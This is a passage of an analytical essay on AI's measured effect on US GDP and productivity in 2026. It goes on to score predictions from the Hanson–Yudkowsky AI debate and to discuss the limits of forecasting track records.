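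The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated the total effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. He puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which is 1.3% of GDP above the earlier trend. He assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. On that assumption, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. The boom began in mid-2024, so it has added 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. Rising share prices have also made people more willing to spend, and together with the data centres this has raised GDP by about 0.6%.

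Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) gets a similar result for the third quarter without a model. Investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Investment in computers grew at a yearly rate of 37.4% that quarter, according to the early estimate in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026), but imports also rose as companies filled data centres with foreign chips.

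Some estimates are far higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Under Furman's assumption about imports, only a quarter of the extra spending adds directly to GDP, so estimates like this depend heavily on whether they subtract imports.

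AI investment may also be replacing other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. He expects the Federal Reserve to respond to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which discourage projects such as housing. To measure what AI has added to growth, we would need to know how much of this other investment would have gone ahead without AI.

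### Looking for AI in the productivity figures

Productivity statistics measure how much people produce per hour, but they can't show why that amount rises. In the third quarter, business output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% and hours worked didn't change, so all of the growth counted as productivity. Some of it may have come from AI, and some from firms that met a burst of demand without hiring, which also raises output per hour for a while.

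*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* explains that the American national accounts have no entry for AI either, so it estimates AI's effect indirectly, by comparing industries. In its main model, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

The timing of the pickup suggests that AI is not its main cause. Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the twelve years before, but ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. Growth also hasn't obviously sped up as AI has improved. Marketplace put productivity growth at 2.7% in 2024, slightly above the 2.4% of the past year. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity seems small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They did most of their analysis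 in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

The time that workers say AI saves them implies an effect of less than 0.4 points a year. Someone who ignored the timing could easily credit AI with the whole 0.8 points and conclude that Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 had come true.

There are stronger signs of AI in particular industries. Since generative AI appeared, productivity in the information sector, which includes software companies, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the past year. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly helps people who work with text and code. But companies that sell AI now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, so the information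 sector's growth may come partly from selling AI rather than from its own workers using it.

Evidence from companies also shows gains in some areas that are hard to find in the economy as a whole. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found a gain of about 30% in two uses of AI but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply. The executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Furman thinks a small effect on the whole economy is starting to appear, and calls the signs "debatable and not large".

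### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

The main disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was over how superhuman AI would arrive, and nobody can score that yet. But their debate also contained smaller claims about how AI would develop. In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong went through some 700 pages of it, including later material up to 2013, and asked whose view would have left a believer less surprised by events. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives these verdicts:

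| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a good route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or software copies of brains? | Copies, by a little | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs become similar | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
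| Does progress depend more on computing power or on algorithms? | Computing power | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Will AI need knowledge that people have built up? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |
| Will AI come from many small improvements or a few big insights? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Hanson, on one reading |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that other ways of weighing the questions would give anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

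In the comments, readers disputed several verdicts. On computing power, the reviewer cited Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a person's, and noted that AlexNet succeeded in 2012 mainly by running old methods on much faster chips. A reader replied that people in 2008 would have got further with today's research papers than with today's chips.

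The numbers in that dispute partly support both men. The 44-fold gain from better image-recognition algorithms, which Davidson also used, was probably larger than the fall in the price of computing between 2012 and 2020. But developers also spent far more, and the computing used in the largest training runs rose more than 10,000-fold. Algorithms therefore mattered more than cheaper chips, but less than cheaper chips and bigger budgets combined. One reader also thought the test behind the 44-fold figure was too narrow to represent algorithmic progress in general.

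The reviewer gave Hanson the point on sharing because nearly all developers now use similar neural networks and reuse one another's work. But the reviewer was mostly scoring whether people share AI software, and Yudkowsky had been writing about AIs that trade thoughts with each other. One reader was astonished by the decision, since language models can't simply swap what they know and companies usually train new ones from scratch. Another replied that developers can merge two models by averaging their internal values, but this works only if both started from the same partly trained model. Developers can also train one model on another's answers.

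Another reader thought the review was too lenient on Hanson about Cyc. Hanson admired the project because he expected AI to need a lot of separately built knowledge. A simple network that learns to do many things by predicting text is very different from that. Yudkowsky has since said that such networks support his side, but the reviewer searched the debate and found no clear prediction of them.

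One reader suggested that each man was clearly right about something, which may be the fairest summary. Yudkowsky did better on how soon AI would come and how general a single system would be. Hanson did better on the importance of computing power, huge investments and large companies that sell their products to the world. Both judgements look stronger now than in 2023, because companies are spending $840 billion a year on data centres and the same general-purpose models write software and solve Olympiad problems.

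The reviewer concluded that forecasters should rely on concepts that have already produced good predictions, as Hanson recommends. Hanson's successful predictions about sharing support this. He noticed that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then settle on a standard one, and he expected the same of AI. But his view of computing power came partly from the experience of older AI researchers, which is evidence from machine learning. He also went wrong in judging particular approaches, such as Cyc and copied brains. On this record, the history of technology was a good guide to how the AI industry would organise itself but little help in choosing the approach that would work.

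### Why these scores settle so little

Many of the scored questions share a cause, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. For example, faster progress in language models would have improved all four of the tournament's AI results. If the four were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in the first table. The superforecasters' probability for the whole set would then be about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. If a single cause decided all four, each group's probability for the set would be the one it gave to the least likely result, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The factor would then be less than four.

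Hanson's two wins on the question of sharing also both depend on developers having settled on neural networks, so a reader could reasonably count them as one.

Successful forecasts are also hard to credit to either kind of evidence alone. Participants in the tournament could reason however they liked. Hanson combined economics with what AI researchers told him, and Epoch AI's forecast from computing power included an assumption about economic growth. A fair comparison would need people to record separate forecasts from each kind of evidence before they knew the outcomes.

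A method can also be right about the economy and wrong about AI, or the reverse. Someone who expected the American economy to keep growing at its usual rate after 2022 has done well so far, but would have been wrong to infer that AI wouldn't improve much, as the Olympiad results showed. Someone who correctly expected AI to improve quickly would have been wrong to infer that growth would soon reach 10%.

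Even a reliable ranking of forecasters might not help us choose which long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the scored questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. The next group of questions, due in 2030, includes the date of the first advanced AI, the share of American GDP from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force. The institute will then be able to score the same people on both AI's abilities and its economic effects.
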